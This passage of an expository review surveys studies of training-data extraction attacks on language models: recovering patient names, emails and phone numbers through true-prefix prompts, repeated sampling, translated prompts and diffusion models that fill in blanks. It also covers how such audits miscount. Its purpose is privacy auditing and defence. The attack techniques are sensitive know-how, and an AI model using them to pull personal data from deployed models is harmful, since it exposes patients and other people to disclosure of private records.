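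The output format can also cause misses. The model fine-tuned on pathology reports had learned to fill in a structured form, and it often did so even when the prompt called for ordinary text. Szep and colleagues checked whether this hid any names by comparing versions trained with and without the structured format. The versions differed by at most one distinct name, so the format probably mattered little in this case.

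### How many samples an extraction takes

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, replace the yes-or-no result with two numbers. A text is *(n, p)-discoverably extractable* if *n* independent samples from its true prefix have a probability of at least *p* of including it at least once. If the probability of the text in a single sample is *p*_z, this means

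$$1-(1-p_z)^n\ge p \qquad\text{or}\qquad n\ge\frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-p_z)}$$

Instead of drawing samples, the tester can run the model once on the prefix followed by the true text and multiply the probabilities of the true tokens. Hayes and colleagues checked this shortcut against 1,000 actual samples for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the two methods agreed. The shortcut covers only text that comes immediately after the prefix, so the tester still needs real samples to also count a surname that comes after a title or first name.

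In one example, a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model predicted the first 36 tokens of a 50-token passage correctly under greedy decoding. The correct 37th token was only its second choice, so greedy decoding chose a wrong token there and failed to reproduce the rest. Given the correct 37th token, the model ranked every remaining token first. Sampling therefore produced the whole passage 16.2% of the time.

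Hayes and colleagues then tested 10,000 passages from the Enron emails. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them from the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, while sampling could extract at most 9.04%, regardless of the number of queries. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. Sampling has a limit because they drew each token from only the 40 most probable, so the model could never generate a passage containing a token outside that set.

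Greedy decoding can overstate the risk from an attacker who makes few queries. If the model gives each of a passage's 50 tokens a 90% probability, greedy decoding always reproduces the passage, but sampling does so only about once in 200 attempts. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, it took more than 17 samples per passage for the number of passages with a 50% chance of appearing to match the number extracted by greedy decoding. The choice of method can also change which model seems safer. Pythia 1B leaked more than GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding, but less under sampling at every number of queries.

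With enough samples, a model might produce almost anything by luck. To check this, Hayes and colleagues ran the same procedure on 10,000 emails from a spam-filtering collection that the model had not been trained on. After 500,000 queries, 4.4% of the Enron passages were extractable with a probability of 90%, compared with 0.3% of the unseen emails. This difference is good evidence of memorization for 50-token passages, but the same reasoning doesn't apply to surnames. A model that gives "Weber" a probability of 1.5% after every "Mr" will almost certainly produce it within 300 samples, in any letter.

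### Memorized and practically extractable

For this reason, Cooper and colleagues call a text *extractably memorized* only if its probability exceeds the threshold set by comparable unseen text and someone can produce it with near certainty within a realistic number of queries.

The two conditions can give very different answers. For *The Da Vinci Code*, Cooper and colleagues took the threshold from a later book by the same author, published after training had ended. By that standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of the novel. Only 12.3% was extractable word for word with a probability of 95% in 100,000 queries. The rest of the memorized text was too improbable to appear. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at a thousand queries a second is nearly seven times the age of the universe. (A better search method can sometimes find improbable text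 for the cost of about 20 samples, so the definition also allows other decoding procedures of similar cost.)

For surnames, the first condition is harder to meet. Even if the base model gives Albrecht a probability of only 0.2%, about 1,500 samples have a 95% chance of including his name at least once. A tester can easily run that many queries, but still has to show that training on his letter made the name more likely.

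An attacker also has to recognise the right answer. Hayes and colleagues point out that a thief can check a credit card number by trying to use it. A researcher who wants to know whose letter he is holding has no such check. If the correct name, Albrecht, has a 1% probability in each sample and he draws 230 samples, he can expect to see it two or three times, probably among many other names that appear at least as often. An audit should therefore report whether the right name appears and how it ranks among the sampled names.

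### Higher probabilities without more hits

A tester who can read the model's probabilities does not need to wait for a name to appear in the output. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 1B on the discharge letters raised the probabilities of the true names without adding direct hits.

This doesn't show that the model had linked names to letters. It may have learned to assign a higher probability to any surname after "Mr", or to repeating names from the prompt. Szep and colleagues also plotted probabilities per token, which mixes the start of a name, which is hard to predict, with the rest, which is easy. For example, a German model can easily predict "recht" after "Alb" without training on a hospital letter.

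A tester can separate a general rise in a name's probability from a rise specific to one patient's letter by also measuring the name in other patients' letters. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of Albrecht from 0.2% to 1.8% in his own letter, and from 0.2% to 0.6% in the others. The general rise accounts for a factor of three, and the remaining factor of three is specific to his letter. Repeating the calculation for patients whose letters were held out of fine-tuning shows how large the specific factor can be without memorization. If theirs is also about three, the model has only become better at matching names to contexts, for instance by learning which surnames are common among patients from a particular region.

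### Lower probabilities without removal

The opposite error is to assume that a defence has removed personal data because the model now gives it a lower probability. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, examined defences that use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that translates a model's internal activity into a small number of active "features". The defender looks for a feature that seems to represent, say, phone numbers, and pushes the model's activity away from it while the model is running. This leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so anything the model has memorized is available again once someone switches the defence off.

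The researchers fine-tuned three models with eight or nine billion parameters on synthetic clinical notes. Each note ended with a name, a patient number, a phone number and an email address. They tested the defence at three depths in each model for each of these four types of data, for a total of 36 cases. In 17 of them, the average log-probability of the true data fell by at least 0.3, which would count as a success by the usual standard.

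Lee and colleagues then added two checks. They measured whether the true tokens had also dropped in the model's ranking, since a token can lose probability and still rank first. They also pushed the model's activity equally hard in random directions, and required the chosen feature to have at least five times the effect of those random pushes. Only one of the 36 cases passed, and only three did when they lowered the requirement to twice the effect.

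In the middle layers of Gemma 2 9B, random pushes had a larger effect than the chosen feature for all four types of data. Such a push may make the model worse at everything. In two of the cases that failed, the defence lowered the model's scores on tests of medical and general knowledge by 12 to 34 percentage points. In the one case that passed, it lowered them by at most one point.

Lee and colleagues ran no full extraction attacks, so their study doesn't prove that the data was still extractable in the other cases. It does show that we can't conclude from a lower probability alone that a defence has changed whatever stores the data. The same doubt applies to the preference-trained 8B model of Szep and colleagues, which had almost stopped writing names.

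### Do other prompts reveal more?

Szep and colleagues call the true-prefix test a lower bound on memorization. Their main evidence is an experiment in which they put a short instruction around the same prefix, asking the model for a faithful continuation. They tried three wordings, here called A, B and C, on the names in the discharge letters:

| Prompt | Base model, direct | Base model, cross-memorization | Fine-tuned, direct | Fine-tuned, cross-memorization |
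|---|---|---|---|---|
| True prefix only | 1 | 1,940 (719) | 1 | 1,604 (1,334) |
| Wording A | 1 | 44,304 (16,923) | 1 | 44,138 (16,843) |
| Wording B | 2 | 45,637 (17,282) | 2 | 46,186 (17,725) |
| Wording C | 0 | 5,921 (2,719) | 1 | 6,527 (3,220) |

They interpret the results to mean that testing with the plain prefix greatly underestimates what the model has memorized. With wording B, the fine-tuned model produced 17,725 different names that appear in the hospital's letters, 13 times as many as with the prefix alone. A hospital that tested only with the plain prefix would be unprepared for someone who phrased the request differently.

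The base model's results suggest a different reading. It had never seen the letters, yet it had 45,637 hits with wording B, only 549 fewer than the fine-tuned model, and slightly more hits than the fine-tuned model with wording A. The instructions seem to have made both models write many more names, and many of those names match an entry in a long inventory. If the fine-tuned model had linked names to letters and wording B had made it produce them, the direct hits should have risen too, but there were only two. Picking names at random from the inventory for the same 46,186 outputs would also give roughly one or two correct names, since the letters contain at least 18,000 different ones.

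The second reading fits the numbers much better, though the 549 extra hits might still include some memorized names. Scoring the same outputs against a control inventory would show whether they do.

Other results count against treating the plain prefix as a lower bound. When the prompt included the first letter of the name, the three wordings reduced the fine-tuned model's direct hits from 91 to between 20 and 29. The 91 came from an unusually high run, but the other four runs had at least 29. On the synthetic financial texts, Szep and colleagues' more elaborate prompts, some with worked examples, recovered between 0.3% and 1.5% of the personal data, compared with 11.3% for the true prefix.

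If its hits come from memory, a successful attack gives a lower bound, since a different prompt might extract more. Elsewhere in the paper, Szep and colleagues call the same test an upper bound, presumably because the tester supplies the exact training text. Without a control, the result is neither a lower nor an upper bound, since guesses can make the count too high and unsuitable prompts can make it too low.

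### Disclosures that contain no matching string

Both tests search the output for particular strings. Suppose the hospital's model writes that "a retired bus driver from Dachau tore his right meniscus in early 2011". Mr Albrecht's neighbours might recognise him, but the output contains no name and no complete date, so both tests would miss it.

The tests also run in only one direction. The tester supplies the medical history and checks for the name, but a curious employer would supply the name and ask about the history. If the model answers "torn meniscus", it may have disclosed a diagnosis, which a test that checks only for names would miss. A tester can reverse the prompt and score the diagnosis. Because torn menisci are common, the model could guess correctly, so this test needs held-out patients as a control even more than the original does.

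Token-level tests can also miss combinations of details that together identify a person. Szep and colleagues count hits for post codes and dates separately. Suppose 200 patients share a post code and their dates of birth are spread over 80 years. A given patient then has about a 1% chance of sharing a date of birth with any of the others. An output with both details will nearly always identify one person, although neither detail would do so alone. The tester should therefore check whether the details in each output fit a single record, and how many other patients they fit.

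### Prompts in another language

Names, email addresses and phone numbers mostly look the same in every language, so a string search can find them in a translated text. In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) took English web passages that led up to an email address, a phone number or a Twitter handle. They translated the passages into French, Italian, Spanish and German, and used both versions as prompts. They found no online copy of any translation in a sample of 600, so the models had probably not seen the translated text.

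The table compares the English prompts with whichever translation worked best:

| Model | Data | Hits in English | Hits in best translation | Share of English count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Twitter handles | 548 | 501 (Italian) | 91.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Email addresses | 328 | 227 (Spanish) | 69.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Phone numbers | 388 | 111 (French and Spanish) | 28.6% |
| GPT-J 6B | Twitter handles | 1,020 | 450 (Italian) | 44.1% |
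| GPT-J 6B | Email addresses | 726 | 121 (French) | 16.7% |
| GPT-J 6B | Phone numbers | 495 | 21 (Spanish) | 4.2% |

GPT-J was trained mainly on English, and its hits carried over much less well than those of the two multilingual models. Nazare and colleagues conclude that multilingual models store personal data in a form that prompts in several languages can retrieve.

Some of these hits may have come from the prompt. A person's name stays the same in translation, and so does a handle that appears earlier in the passage, so a model can copy or construct the answer in any language. The study has no control passages with personal data the models had never seen. Phone numbers are harder to construct from a name, and they carried over least between languages, as one would expect if copying explained many of the other hits.

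A further experiment supports memorization. When Nazare and colleagues paraphrased the English passages in English, the models produced only a quarter to a third as many handles and email addresses as they had with the originals. Faithful translations worked much better in the multilingual models. If the models had only been copying names, a paraphrase that mentioned the same people should have worked about as well as a translation. However, the paraphrases also changed the order in which people and things appeared, which may have moved a useful cue away from the end of the prompt.

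For every model and type of data, the original English prompt gave the most hits. A hospital whose letters are in German should therefore begin with German prompts, and add translations when it tests a multilingual model or a defence. Nazare and colleagues cite earlier work in which models that had unlearned a fact in English could still state it in Spanish or Chinese.

### Near-duplicates in the training data

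A search for exact strings can also underestimate how often a model has seen something in training. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, planted 100-token canaries in training data together with altered copies. They measured how well an attack could tell the planted canaries from canaries left out of the data, and worked out how many exact copies would have had the same effect.

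A copy with 10 of its 100 tokens replaced counted for 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy, depending on the model. Even with half the tokens replaced, it counted for 0.13 to 0.19. Paraphrases counted for 0.13 to 0.34, and those that kept more of the original wording had more effect. A copy with 15 tokens replaced by random ones counted for 0.43, more than any of the paraphrases, although the replacements often made it nonsensical. The models had apparently memorized sequences of tokens much more than their meaning.

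Deleting exact duplicates from a hospital's files doesn't remove all the repetition. If a patient has two letters that differ only in a few dates and measurements, the model may learn from them almost as if it had seen one letter twice.

The figures don't apply directly to names in a template. In the canary experiment, Shilov and colleagues replaced tokens at random, so each original token survived in most of the lightly altered copies. In a hospital's standard letter, the patient's name is the part that changes from one copy to the next. Training on many such letters may teach the model the template well without making any one patient's name more likely.

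Both this study and the paraphrase experiment by Nazare and colleagues suggest that exact wording matters a lot, which gives some support to tests that use the true prefix. But Shilov and colleagues measured how paraphrases in the training data affect memorization of the original text, not how often a model discloses facts about a person in its own words.

### Models that fill in blanks

The models discussed so far all write from left to right. A *diffusion language model* starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, in any order and often several at a time. In *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model of each kind on the same data, then fine-tuned both on the Enron emails. They used 3,000 true prefixes that preceded an email address, and counted an address as extracted if 10,000 queries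 had at least a 50% chance of producing it.

The left-to-right model leaked 213 addresses. The small diffusion model leaked 16 when it filled in one token at a time and none when it filled in all the blanks in a single step. LLaDA-8B, a larger diffusion model fine-tuned on the same emails, leaked 179 one token at a time and 9 in a single step. It was also originally trained on about 150 times as much text, so its size may not be the only reason it leaked more than the small diffusion model.

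The number of steps matters because each correct token helps the model predict the next. If the model has already filled in "albrecht@", it is more likely to get the domain right. A tester who uses a fast setting with few steps may therefore miss data that a slower setting would reveal.

A test with only a prefix also suits left-to-right models better than diffusion models. A diffusion model can use the text on both sides of a blank, so an attacker who has a letter with only the name blacked out can give it the text before and after the name. The small diffusion model's low count shows that it leaked less in this test, which used none of the text after the address.

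### Limits of the published results

Szep and colleagues tested models with up to 12 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently. Models that write out their reasoning before they answer may also behave differently, since a name could appear in the reasoning but not in the answer.

They also used adapter-based fine-tuning, which trains only a small set of added parameters. In one comparison, they made the adapter eight times as large. With the enhanced prefix, direct hits stayed at 40, while the number of different names rose from 17 to 23. With 32 samples per prefix, hits stayed at 849, while the number of different names rose from 165 to 199. The larger adapter may have memorized a wider range of names, but with differences this small, a comparison across several training runs would be more convincing. They didn't test training all the parameters, which could have a larger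 effect.

Only the smallest Llama model had repeated training runs, and the partly automated labelling of the discharge letters may have missed some names.

Szep and colleagues assume an attacker who has part of the training data but can only send prompts and read the outputs. Many real attackers would lack the true prefixes, so the direct test may overstate the risk from them. Someone who has obtained the model itself could also read its probabilities, train it further, or examine its parameters. Szep and colleagues leave attacks that use the model's internals to later work, so their counts are little help in judging the risk if a hospital publishes its model or loses control of a copy.
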